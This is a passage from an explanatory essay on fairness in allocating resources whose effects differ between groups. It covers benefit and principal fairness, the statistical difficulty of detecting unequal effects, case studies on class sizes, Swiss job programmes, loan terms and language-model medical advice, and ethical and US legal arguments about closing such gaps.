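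If the decision-maker only wants to limit the difference in access, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest capping it. With a cap of 20 percentage points, the team uses a lower cut-off on actual benefit for women than for men, and operates on 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The cap can also be calculated from the adjusted benefits, as the difference in access that would exist in a world without the unfair path. Capping the difference and allocating by adjusted benefit then select the same patients, as long as the adjustment does not change the order of benefits within either sex.

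They also applied the method to 50,827 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, of whom doctors put 10.6% on a ventilator in the first 48 hours. They based the outcome on the patient's oxygen level over the next three hours. Doctors ventilated men 2.2 percentage points more often than women, and 1.6 points of this difference came from the direct path. At every level of estimated benefit, women were less likely to get a ventilator. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit would have cut the difference to 0.9 points, and removing the direct effect of sex on the benefit would have cut it to 0.7. These estimates adjust for age, breathing rate, blood oxygen and a score for organ failure. Doctors knew more than that about their patients, so part of the apparent bias may reflect information missing from the records.

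### Fairness by what would actually happen

Benefit fairness compares people by their expected benefit. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) instead proposes comparing them by what the resource would actually do for them. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the resource and one without, and people with the same pair form a principal stratum. For surgery, the four strata are those it would save, those it would kill, those who would live either way and those who would die either way. A rule satisfies principal fairness if, within each stratum, both groups have the same chance of receiving the resource.

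Imai and Jiang illustrate principal fairness with an invented example in which judges decide whether to detain people before trial. The judges detain 80% of the people who would commit a crime whether or not they were detained, 20% of those who would not commit one either way, and 50% of the rest. These rates are the same in groups A and B, so the judges satisfy principal fairness. But they detain 50% of group A and 44% of group B, because A contains more people who would commit a crime either way.

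Like benefit fairness, principal fairness does not treat race as a cause, since it depends only on what would happen under different decisions. Yet the two criteria can conflict. In the surgery example, of the patients whom surgery would save, surgeons following the benefit-fair rule operate on seven eighths of the men but only half of the women. They cannot tell which patients surgery would save, because they know only each patient's severity.

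They cannot learn this from the data either, for the same reason that they cannot learn the distribution of individual gains. If 60% of patients in a randomised trial survive with surgery and 40% survive without it, surgery may save 20% of patients and kill nobody, or save 60% and kill 40%. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in general, neither observational nor experimental data are enough to determine whether a rule satisfies principal fairness.

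Imai and Jiang make the criterion checkable by adding two assumptions. One is that the recorded characteristics include everything that influenced the decision. The other is monotonicity, which for surgery means that it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. The surgery can then change survival only by saving people, so:

share of savable patients who had surgery = (actual survival − survival if nobody had surgery) ÷ (survival if everybody had surgery − survival if nobody had surgery)

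For men under the benefit-fair rule, this is (56.1 − 36.7) ÷ (58.9 − 36.7), or seven eighths. For women, it is (48.9 − 43.3) ÷ (54.4 − 43.3), or one half. The formula gives the right answers because surgery never kills anyone in the example. Real surgery sometimes does, as Plečko and Bareinboim point out, and detention may lead some people to commit crimes they would not have committed if released. For a housing subsidy, monotonicity would mean that moving never lowers anyone's income, which is plausible for most people but not for everyone.

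### A cost to everybody

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise an objection that would apply even if the strata were visible. They consider decision-makers who all want more good outcomes but differ in how much they also want to give one group a larger share of the resource. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if every one of these decision-makers would prefer some other feasible policy. They prove that, in almost every population, any policy that satisfies principal fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's group would not change the decision about them.

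The argument about principal fairness starts with efficient policies, which give the resource to everyone above some cut-off in each group because the decision-makers agree on how to rank people within a group. Equal treatment in one stratum means that one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the budget then determines both. Neither cut-off can be adjusted further, so equal treatment in the remaining strata could happen only by coincidence.

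Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated college applicants, where one racial group has had fewer educational opportunities. For each fairness definition they tested, they found another policy that produced more graduates and admitted more students from that group. Counterfactual fairness did worst because, in this example, it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores.

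Someone who thinks that equally affected people have a right to equal treatment could object that the theorem ignores this right, since its decision-makers care only about who receives the resource and what outcomes follow. This position is coherent, but its supporters would have to defend a policy that produces less benefit overall and gives fewer places to the disadvantaged group.

The basic form of benefit fairness avoids the objection because it maximises the total benefit. The adjusted version avoids it only if the adjustment preserves the order of benefits within each group. Otherwise, the decision-maker passes over some people for members of the same group who would gain less, and could increase the total benefit without changing either group's share. The theorem does not cover bounded privilege and impact remediation, because they limit outcomes instead of decisions. In the New York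 schools, however, impact remediation without "do no harm" also left every group worse off than it needed to be.

### Which gap remains

Each rule can be applied to the housing example, assuming equal groups, enough money for half of all residents, and discrimination as the cause of the unequal gains. Impact remediation here includes an extra step, which is to choose the allocation with the largest total from those with the smallest gap.

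| Rule | Share of w / b | Average in w / b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded privilege, τ above 20 and up to 70 | 0% / 100% | 300 / 380 | −80 |
| Bounded privilege, τ above 70 | 100% / 0% | 450 / 280 | 170 |
| Impact remediation | 32% / 68% | 348 / 348 | 0 |
| Benefit fairness | 100% / 0% | 450 / 280 | 170 |
| Benefit fairness, shares at most 20 points apart | 60% / 40% | 390 / 320 | 70 |
| Benefit fairness, adjusted for discrimination | 50% / 50% | 375 / 330 | 45 |

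Benefit fairness leaves the largest gap possible. Everyone in w has an expected benefit of 150 and everyone in b has one of 100, so the requirement to treat people with the same expected benefit equally never applies across the two groups. The cap of 20 points gives the 60/40 rule from the start of the example. Adjusting for discrimination raises every expected benefit in b to 150, so all residents tie and a single lottery decides. The lottery removes the difference in access but leaves the baseline gap of 20 and another 25 from the unequal gains.

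A tight limit on privilege leaves each member of w 20 better off than they would be in b, even though b is ahead by 80 on average. Impact remediation closes the gap in average income entirely, but it has to make up for the baseline gap, which the programme did not cause, and it gives subsidies to more than twice as many people in b as in w. When the whole gain is in g, moderation breaking leaves exactly the baseline gap.

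## How reliably can unequal effects be detected, and what has been found?

The rules in the last two sections assume that the gains are known, such as 150 in w and 100 in b. A city applying them has to estimate those gains from records of who received the subsidy and what they earned later. Estimating the difference between two gains is much harder than finding out whether a programme works, and some mistakes produce convincing evidence of an interaction where none exists.

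### When someone chose the recipients

Suppose the subsidy adds 100 to everyone's earnings, but caseworkers rather than a lottery decide who gets it. In w they favour people who would have earned 50 more than the others anyway, and in b they choose at random. Comparing recipients with non-recipients then shows a gain of 150 in w and 100 in b. These figures match the housing example, but here the true gain is the same in both groups.

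Each comparison measures the average gain of the recipients plus the difference between what recipients and non-recipients would have earned without the subsidy. If caseworkers had favoured promising people to the same degree in both groups, the extra 50 would appear in both estimates and cancel out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. So two biased estimates can still give the right interaction, but only if the biases are equal. This is a strong assumption, because caseworkers may be treating the groups differently in other ways.

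In Swiss records of unemployed people, someone with good prospects often finds work before a caseworker assigns a course. The records list that person under "no programme", which makes going without a course look effective. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, and Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, both address this by predicting when each person without a course would have started one and dropping those who had already found work by then. Zezulka and Genin removed 5,076 people this way. They compare the problem to a drug trial that counts patients who recover before being assigned a treatment as successes for the placebo. If men leave the register early more often than women, counting early leavers under "no programme" would also create a false difference in effects by sex.

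Otherwise, researchers adjust for recorded characteristics and hope that these include everything that guided the decision. Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, use the COMPAS data to estimate how releasing defendants before trial affects rearrest, adjusting for age, sex and number of prior arrests. Judges know far more than this about a defendant, so the adjustment may leave out factors that influenced their decisions.

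Their method can also force the average estimated effect to be nearly the same in both racial groups, so that a rule based on the estimates treats the groups more alike. In their case study, this cut the racial disparity in the rule's decisions from 0.32 to 0.09 and raised the estimated risk of rearrest from 0.27 to 0.34, which they call a small impact. A designer may accept that increase in risk, but an auditor shouldn't use the constrained estimates to look for unequal effects, because the constraint removes most of any difference in average effect between the groups.

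### Amounts that a group rarely receives

To estimate a gain in group b, a researcher needs members of b who got the resource and comparable members who did not. Statisticians call this requirement overlap or positivity. Suppose the records cover 1,000 people in each group, and incomes vary with a standard deviation of 200. If half of w received the subsidy, the standard error of w's estimated gain (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 13. If only 20 people in b received it, the standard error of b's estimated gain is about 45, nearly as large as the interaction of 50 that the researcher wants to find. Adding another thousand members of b without subsidies would hardly reduce that error.

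If nobody in some part of b received the resource, a model can still produce an estimate there, but only by extrapolating from other people. Such gaps are more likely when the resource comes in varying amounts, like days of attendance in the infant health experiment, because each amount needs its own comparison.

Researchers often drop the people for whom they lack comparisons. Bearth and colleagues kept only the German-speaking cantons, about two thirds of the population, because the other cantons had overlap problems. They then trimmed another 5,484 of the remaining 64,262 people, or 8.5%. Dropping people in this way makes the estimates more trustworthy, but it removes those whom caseworkers almost always treated in one way, and an auditor might be particularly interested in them.

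### Why an interaction needs so many people

Even a perfect lottery leaves the problem of sample size. Take a trial with N people, half from each group, and give the subsidy to half of each group at random. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome. The average effect compares N/2 people with N/2 people, so its standard error is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The effect within one group compares only N/4 people with N/4 people, so its squared standard error is 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, one per group, and the squared errors of independent estimates add up:

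√(8σ²/N + 8σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. To detect an interaction as reliably as an average effect of the same size, a researcher has to halve the interaction's standard error. This takes four times as many people, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, its standard error has to be halved again, which takes sixteen times the original number of people.

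The table applies this to the housing example, where the average gain is 125 with a standard deviation of 200. It shows how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. That chance requires a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error.

| What the trial should detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average gain | 125 | about 80 |
| An interaction as large as the average gain | 125 | about 320 |
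| An interaction half as large | 62.5 | about 1,280 |
| The actual interaction in the example | 50 | about 2,000 |

These figures are for groups of equal size. If b were only 10% of the participants, the last row would rise to about 5,600.

A trial with 80 people could also lead researchers into a common error. If the estimates happened to equal the true gains, each with a standard error of 63, the gain of 150 in w would be statistically significant and the gain of 100 in b would not. Researchers could then report that the subsidy works for w and has no demonstrated effect for b. But the difference between the gains is 50, with a standard error of 89, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the groups gain differently.

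### Looking at many groups

Researchers usually test for unequal effects across several characteristics, such as sex, race, age, region and combinations of these. If the resource works equally well for everyone and a researcher runs 20 independent interaction tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this nearly doubles the number of people needed to detect an interaction, compared with the numbers in the table.

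Searching for the group with the largest gain adds another distortion, because the group that ranks first usually does so partly by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing groups or rules on one part of the data and measuring gains on another. Bearth and colleagues used 40% of their sample to train the model of effects, 40% to build the allocation rule and 20% to evaluate it. Splitting the sample makes the evaluation less biased but leaves fewer people for each step.

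### The people a rule should have reached

A large trial can establish the average gain in each group, but not which individuals gained. Even with a randomised trial, an auditor therefore generally can't determine whether a rule reaches the same share of the people it would help in each group, unless the resource never harms anyone. Principal fairness faces the same obstacle.

In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) calculate the range in which the rates must lie if the resource harms some people. They assume a limit on how common harm can be, and the range widens as that limit rises.

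Suppose a rule enrols half of each group in a job-training course. In w, the course raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points among those enrolled and would have raised it by 2 points among the rest. In b, the figures are 6 and 4 points. If the course harms nobody, then out of every 100 members of w, it helps 5 of the 50 enrolled and would have helped 1 of the 50 left out. The rule therefore reaches 5 of the 6 people the course could help, or 83%. In b, it reaches 3 of 5, or 60%.

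Now suppose the course also costs some people a job, perhaps because they stop searching while they attend. An average gain of 10 points could then mean that the course helps 12% and harms 2%. Let B be the largest share that the course could harm among people with the same characteristics. The lowest possible rate comes from assuming that all the hidden harm, and the extra people helped that must balance it, is among those the rule left out. The highest comes from assuming that it is all among those enrolled:

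lowest = r₁τ₁ / (r₁τ₁ + r₀(τ₀ + B))

highest = r₁(τ₁ + B) / (r₁(τ₁ + B) + r₀τ₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the shares of the group that the rule enrols and leaves out, and τ₁ and τ₀ are the average gains of the people in each share. The formulas also cap B wherever the data show that harm that large is impossible, since only people who would have found a job without the course can miss out on one by taking it.

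| Largest share harmed, B | Rate in w | Rate in b | Rate in w minus rate in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 60% | 23 points |
| 2% | 71% to 86% | 50% to 67% | 5 to 36 points |
| 5% | 59% to 88% | 40% to 73% | −15 to 48 points |

If the course harms at most 2% of people, the auditor can still conclude that the rule serves w better. If the limit is 5%, the rule might serve b better. The bounds are sharp, which means that for every value between them, some pattern of gains and harms fits the data and produces that value. More participants wouldn't narrow them.

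Kallus and Zhou apply this to a randomised trial in France that assigned 3,385 of about 7,950 job-seekers to a publicly run training programme and the rest to a control group. The programme raised employment by 2.3 percentage points on average. They used half of the data to estimate each person's expected gain, and the other half to assess hypothetical rules that would train everyone whose expected gain was above a cut-off. They repeated this over 50 random splits and averaged the results.

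The rules reached responders (people whom the training would help) about equally often whether they were French or foreign, women or men. But they missed responders aged 26 or over up to 10 percentage points more often than younger ones. They were also more likely to rank a younger non-responder above an older responder than an older non-responder above a younger responder. The bounds were wide because so few people responded to the programme.

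The finding is about unequal amounts of training among people who would benefit, under a rule that nobody has adopted. The trial would have needed about 32,000 people to detect a 2.3-point difference between two groups of equal size as clearly as it detected the average effect.

### Passing a test on the average

Auditors also test the allocation itself. A common test compares the groups' chances of getting the resource among people with the same characteristics, then averages the differences over everyone. If the average is zero, group membership appears to have no effect on the decision. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026) show in *Masked Unfairness* that a rule can pass this test while treating the groups very differently within each set of people with the same characteristics. They call this causal masking.

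Their example is a university with two departments. Here it is with 1,500 applicants:

| Department | Group | Applicants | Would graduate if admitted | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Minority | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| First | Majority | 900 | 50% | 0 |
| Second | Minority | 400 | 25% | 0 |
| Second | Majority | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The majority's admission rate is 50 points lower than the minority's in the first department and 100 points higher in the second. The first department has two thirds of the applicants and the second has one third, so the average difference is ⅔ × (−50) + ⅓ × 100 = 0. Both groups also have the same raw admission rate, 10%. Yet 900 majority applicants to the first department and 400 minority applicants to the second had no chance of admission.

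The university has a reason to prefer this rule, because 125 of the 150 students it admits (83%) graduate, while a rule that treated the groups equally within each department could reach at most 50%. All the majority students admitted under the university's rule graduate, but only half of the minority students do, so the targeting is very unequal even though the shares are equal. In Yu and Elwert's decomposition, this difference would appear in the selection part.

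Masking can arise without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues set up a linear programme that maximises a reward while keeping the average difference at zero. They prove that masking earns a higher reward than the best truly equal rule in almost every case where the strata differ in their mix of groups or in their outcomes. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large advantage, and it may be tiny. But in 100,000 randomly generated cases, allowing a slight departure from a zero average raised the reward a lot, and by much more than allowing the same departure from the equal rule.

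They also simulated parole decisions with the COMPAS data. Each rule had to release at least a tenth of defendants and was designed to minimise reoffending within two years. They tested each rule's decisions on larger and larger samples until a test rejected it. The rule that used race freely was rejected first. Rejecting the masked rule took a sample more than five times as large, even when the auditor tested every stratum as well as the average, and the difference grew with the number of strata. As with the sample sizes above, this is because a test on the average pools everyone, while a test of each stratum divides the same people into small groups.

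Yang and colleagues conclude that regulators should examine the decision model as well as its decisions. With access to the model, an auditor can enter the same applicant twice, changing only the group, so sampling error no longer matters. This test doesn't work when caseworkers make the decisions.

### Class sizes in Tennessee

The clearest evidence of unequal effects comes from trials that assign the resource at random and are large enough to compare groups. Tennessee's Project STAR, which began in 1985, randomly assigned about 11,600 pupils in their first years of school to small or regular classes. The economists Alan Krueger and Diane Whitmore found that small classes raised Black pupils' test scores by 7 to 10 percentile points and white pupils' scores by 3 to 4. Because Black pupils had been behind, equal access to small classes narrowed the gap. The trial does not show why Black pupils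 gained more.

### Job programmes in Switzerland

Two studies, one by Bearth and colleagues and the other by Zezulka and Genin, use the same Swiss records of people aged 24 to 55 who were unemployed in 2003. Caseworkers could assign them to programmes such as vocational, computer or language courses, but about three quarters received none. The studies address different questions, and at first their findings seem to conflict on whether equal allocation does any harm.

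Bearth and colleagues count how many of the 31 months after the start of a programme a person spent in work. They search for simple decision trees that assign people to programmes, aiming for assignments unrelated to sex and nationality. To do this, they replace a person's age, past earnings and education with the person's rank on each within their own group. They measure the remaining link between group and programme with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

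| Rule | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| What caseworkers did | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Simple tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Simple tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Simple tree with adjusted characteristics | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everybody | 17.87 | 0 |

Making the allocation nearly equal barely reduced the simple trees' performance. The comparison with the caseworkers is less informative because the trees assign everyone to a course and don't account for budgets.

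The table also gives indirect evidence about unequal effects. Letting the tree use sex and nationality added only 0.03 months of work, less than a day. If men and women had needed very different programmes, the gain should have been larger. But this information helps only when it changes which programme is best. A computer course that added five months of work for men and two for women could still be the best choice for both, and the difference would not appear in the table.

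Compared with the tree that only left out sex and nationality, the tree adjusted for equal allocation lowered expected employment by one to two months on average for 577 people and raised it by a similar amount for 595. Nearly everyone else was unaffected. Both affected groups were older and had earned less than the people who were unaffected. When Bearth and colleagues looked only at employment in later months, the tree without sex and nationality produced a more unequal allocation than the tree that used them, so leaving out these attributes did not reliably make allocation more equal.

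In Zezulka and Genin's data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men stayed unemployed for at least a year, a gap of 3.9 points. They simulated an employment service that gives priority to people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, as in Flanders. Each person in turn is assigned to the programme with the largest estimated effect that still has places. They compared ordinary risk scores with scores constrained to satisfy "equal opportunity", which here means that among people who will stay unemployed, the model flags the same share of women as of men.

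| Places and risk scores | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the simulated policy | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Existing places, ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Existing places, constrained scores | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times the places, ordinary scores | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Five times the places, constrained scores | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

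Women have higher predicted risks, so ordinary scores give them more places in the effective programmes. The constraint makes the distributions of men's and women's scores more alike, which shifts places from women to men. In this simulation, ordinary scores narrow the gap mainly because they give women more of the resource, so the result mostly reflects unequal amounts.

This is compatible with the finding that equal allocation lowers average employment only slightly. Bearth and colleagues measure average employment and assume unlimited places, so moving a course from a woman to a man has little effect on the average. Zezulka and Genin limit the places and look at who ends up unemployed, and in their analysis the same move widens the gap. Their larger simulation also assumes that the programmes stay as effective with five times as many participants, which is too optimistic if a course mainly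 helps its participants get ahead of other applicants for the same jobs.

The estimated effects behind these simulations are less certain than they look. Zezulka and Genin find that vocational courses lower the risk of long-term unemployment by 11.12 percentage points, and they report a 95% interval with 11.12 at both ends. Caseworkers sent only about 840 of the 64,296 people in the data (1.3%) on such courses. In a group of that size, chance alone typically moves the unemployment rate by 1.7 points. If half of the 840 were men and half were women, the difference between their gains would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a difference of less than about 6.6 points would not be statistically significant. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual effects.

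### Loan terms for women and men

Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, treat the terms of a loan, such as its size and duration, as the resource, whereas much research on lending looks only at whether the bank approved the loan. They train a generative neural network on past loans, then use it to predict the terms each woman would have received as a man, and each man as a woman. They report a total disparity and a direct one, which holds income and other characteristics fixed. They also predict whether the new terms would have changed the outcome.

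They use 2017 mortgage data from New York and Texas and two other datasets, Home Credit and German Credit. In the mortgage data, the outcome is whether the bank and applicant agreed on a loan. In the other two, it is repayment. The table shows the median change in the size of women's loans if the lender had treated the women as men.

| Data | Total change | Direct change |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, New York | +$29,460 | +$6,650 |
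| Mortgages, Texas | +$19,430 | +$2,670 |
| Home Credit | +7,886 rupees | −817 rupees |
| German Credit | +253 marks | +165 marks |

Women got smaller loans than they would have as men in all four datasets, and in the mortgage data most of the difference comes through income and other characteristics. Home Credit is an exception when only the direct effect of gender is counted. By Majumdar and colleagues' own figures, the same women would have had smaller loans and higher yearly payments as men, although their text says that women directly received smaller loans with higher payments.

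The bank may not be responsible for all of the difference in loan amounts. The framework assumes that the bank sets the terms, but if women applied for smaller mortgages, part of the $29,460 reflects what they asked for. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that affected both terms and repayment, and that the terms offered to men are plausible for women. Majumdar and colleagues support the last assumption by showing that men's and women's terms overlap overall, but the estimates require overlap among men and women with the same characteristics.

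Whether the same loan affects women and men differently is a separate question. The effects on repayment are largest in the German Credit dataset. With women's loan terms, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, and 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. With men's terms, 2% of the women who defaulted would have repaid, and 3.5% of the women who repaid would have defaulted. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the larger loans harmed men.

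The percentages have different bases, so they must be converted before being compared. If three in ten borrowers of each sex default, smaller loans would raise men's repayment rate by 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.7 points, and larger loans would lower women's by 0.7 × 3.5 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.85 points. The loans change by about 250 marks in both cases. A similar change in loan size therefore has a similar effect on men and women, and these figures give no sign of an interaction. German Credit contains only 1,000 loans, however, so the evidence is weak either way.

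Majumdar and colleagues also estimate what would happen if the lenders gave men the same terms as women. In German Credit, the bank's expected loss on a default would fall from 1,164 to 940 marks, and men's expected interest would fall from 496 to 394 marks. Men would pay less interest partly because they would borrow less, which may not be a gain for someone who needed the larger loan.

### Advice from language models

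Researchers have begun to test whether language models recommend different resources to different groups by giving a model the same case many times and changing only the description of the person. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, did this with 1,000 emergency department cases and nine models, producing more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found that models advising on salary negotiations suggested lower figures to women than to equally qualified men.

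Labs have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of these differences may have changed. Both studies measure unequal amounts cleanly, because the researchers set the description themselves and kept the rest of the case the same, but they don't measure effects on outcomes, since no patient had a scan and no one negotiated a salary based on the answers. An unnecessary invasive procedure can also harm the patient who gets it, so we can't tell from the recommendations alone which group the models would have left worse off.

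## Should a gap caused by unequal effects be closed?

Even a city that had measured both gains exactly would still have to decide whether to do anything about the difference between them. The case for acting has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gap between the groups in this outcome matters.
2. The allocation rule adds to the gap, because the resource does more for the group that is already ahead.
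3. Decision-makers are responsible for what their rules add.
4. So they should choose a rule that offsets the addition.

The argument requires less than equality. In the housing example, the gap would be 20 without any programme, so the city only has to bring it back down to 20, which it can do by subsidising 40% of w and 60% of b.

### Does the gap matter?

Some gaps are harmless or even deliberate. Gultchin and colleagues recommend moderation breaking only where a disparity is illegitimate. For an income tax that favours working mothers on purpose, they suggest the equal benefit constraint instead, because a government redesigning the tax would want to keep that advantage.

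A more general objection is that poverty is experienced by individuals, so the city should help whoever is worst off and ignore group averages. In the housing example, giving more weight to poorer people does not necessarily favour b, even though b has the lower average income. Suppose everyone in a group earns its average, and the city values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to a person's income. A subsidy raises incomes in w from 300 to 450, or 50%, and in b from 280 to 380, or 36%, so the city would still give every subsidy to w. It would put b first only if the value of a dollar fell faster than the inverse cube of income.

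Someone who cares about the gap between groups needs a reason beyond concern for the poor. One reason is that group gaps persist across generations, since children who grow up in poorer neighbourhoods tend to go to worse schools and earn less. Another is that a person whom employers underpay because of race has a complaint that an equally poor person without that history does not. These reasons are convincing for gaps by race and sex in most countries, but they would be weak for a gap between people born in March and everyone else.

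### Does the rule add to it?

If the city subsidises half of each group, the gap is 45, which is 25 more than without the programme. Both the city and the employers contribute to this increase, because it would disappear if either the employers stopped discriminating or the city stopped handing out subsidies. An opponent could say that the city adds none of it, because it treats both groups identically and the employers discriminate, but the increase still depends on the subsidies.

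The opponent's objection to the comparison is stronger. The subsidies add 25 compared with no programme, but the city would probably have spent the money on something else. If the alternative was a road that mostly w would use, the subsidies might leave a smaller gap than the road would have. A city that knows what the alternative was should use it as the comparison.

### Is the city responsible?

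Offsetting the 25 also harms members of w who did nothing wrong. Each one who loses a subsidy gives up 150, while the employers who caused the problem lose nothing. On this view, the city should treat its residents alike and prosecute the employers.

Prosecution would be the better remedy if it worked quickly, but the city has to allocate this year's subsidies before it knows whether prosecution will work. Nobody in w has a prior claim to a subsidy, because there are only enough for half of the residents and any rule will leave the rest without one. Idan and Li's argument for holding firms responsible for unequal responses also applies here, and the responsibility seems stronger for a government spending everybody's taxes than for a shop sending out coupons.

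### Lives and incomes

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because offsetting unequal effects can require giving up too much. Suppose there are 1,000 doses of a drug for a fatal disease and 1,000 patients in each group. For biological reasons, the drug saves 30 of every 100 patients treated in w and 20 of every 100 in b.

| Rule | Doses for w / b | Lives saved in w / b | Total |
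|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 1,000 / 0 | 300 / 0 | 300 |
| Equal shares | 500 / 500 | 150 / 100 | 250 |
| Equal gains | 400 / 600 | 120 / 120 | 240 |

Equalising the gains lets 60 more people die. Someone who thinks every patient has an equal claim to a dose might accept losing 50 lives under equal shares. Equal gains are much harder to defend. They give patients in b a better chance of a dose because the drug works less well for them.

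Income differs from this because the total itself may reflect the discrimination. If employers pay members of b less for the same work, a subsidy in b could add 150 to the recipient's output, as much as in w, but only 100 to the recipient's wages, with the employer keeping the other 50. Moving a subsidy from w to b would then leave total output unchanged, although a city that counts only its residents' wages would record a loss of 50. If employers instead refuse to give members of b jobs that use their skills, the lost output is real.

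The city could also close the gap by transferring money afterwards. If it gave every subsidy to w and then moved 85 from each member of w to each member of b, both groups would average 365, compared with 348 under the rule that equalises incomes through the subsidies alone. Economists often prefer to maximise the total and then redistribute it through taxes, but this works only if someone actually levies the tax. A tax based on race would face more serious legal problems than the subsidies, while a tax based on income would return only part of the money to b. No tax could compensate the people who died because the drug went to someone else.

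### Levelling down

In the moderation-breaking experiment, the white-majority schools lost funding that nobody else received. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known objection to such levelling down in a 1991 lecture. He argued that if equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, by removing an inequality between them and the blind. Parfit thought this would not make the world better in any respect.

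Schooling is a partial exception, because some of its value depends on rank. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued in 2006 that taking such a good away from people who are ahead can help those behind in absolute terms. In the tutoring example, the rule with the largest total raised one student's score by 45 points and the other's by 20. If the students started level and the higher score wins the only university place, the student who gained 20 would have had a better chance of getting it if neither had been tutored. But tutoring also teaches things that are useful whoever wins the place, and both students would lose that benefit if it were cancelled.

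Levelling down can also hurt the group that a fairness constraint is supposed to help. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) shows when this happens under the best possible yes-or-no rule, such as a lender's rule for approving loans. The paper considers three constraints, which require groups to have equal approval rates overall, among qualified people, or among unqualified people. For each constraint, it compares rules that are allowed to use group membership with rules that are not.

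In a hypothetical example of the difference, a lender makes money on applicants who are more than 50% likely to repay, and the groups are the same size.

| Neighbourhood | Share of w | Share of b | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Centre | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Port | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Without a constraint, the lender approves applicants from the suburb and the centre, who make up 90% of group w and 50% of group b. Now suppose it must approve equal shares of both groups.

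| Rule | Approved in w | Approved in b |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 50% |
| Equal rates, lender may use group membership | 50% | 50% |
| Equal rates, lender may not use it | 30% | 30% |

A lender that is allowed to use group membership equalises the rates by turning down some members of w from the suburb. If it isn't allowed to, it has to treat everyone in the suburb alike. It could equalise the rates by approving applicants from the port, but those loans would lose a lot of money, so it refuses everyone in the suburb instead. The members of b who live there are refused because they resemble members of w. Yang, Chang and Chen call such people "masked" candidates.

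They prove that a rule using group membership never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate and never raises the other group's. The disadvantaged group may still not benefit. In the example, b gains nothing and w loses 40 points. When the rule approves more members of b, the extra borrowers are less likely to repay, and a default can damage their credit records.

When the rule does not use group membership, equalising the rates can make both groups lose or both gain. If people in the port were 45% likely to repay and people in the suburb 80%, the lender would equalise the rates by approving everybody. The theorems do not cover unequal gains or a fixed budget. If a city gives out all of a fixed number of subsidies, the two groups' shares cannot both fall.

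### Treating groups differently under US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions on race or sex. Under this ban, a fairness constraint on lenders can hurt the people it is meant to help.

American law has two concepts of discrimination, and allocation rules can lead to claims under both. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, so a city that uses race to subsidise 40% of w and 60% of b risks such a claim from w. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more without enough justification, so a city that ranks everyone by expected gain, and therefore subsidises only w, risks such a claim from b. Subsidising the same share of each group leaves b 25 further behind but would probably lead to neither claim, because disparate impact cases usually compare how often each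 group is selected, not how much each group benefits.

The rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates did better, because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

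A disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, has had three steps since 1991. The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

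The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach since April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025), the order seeks to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible. The agencies have followed it in each of the main areas:

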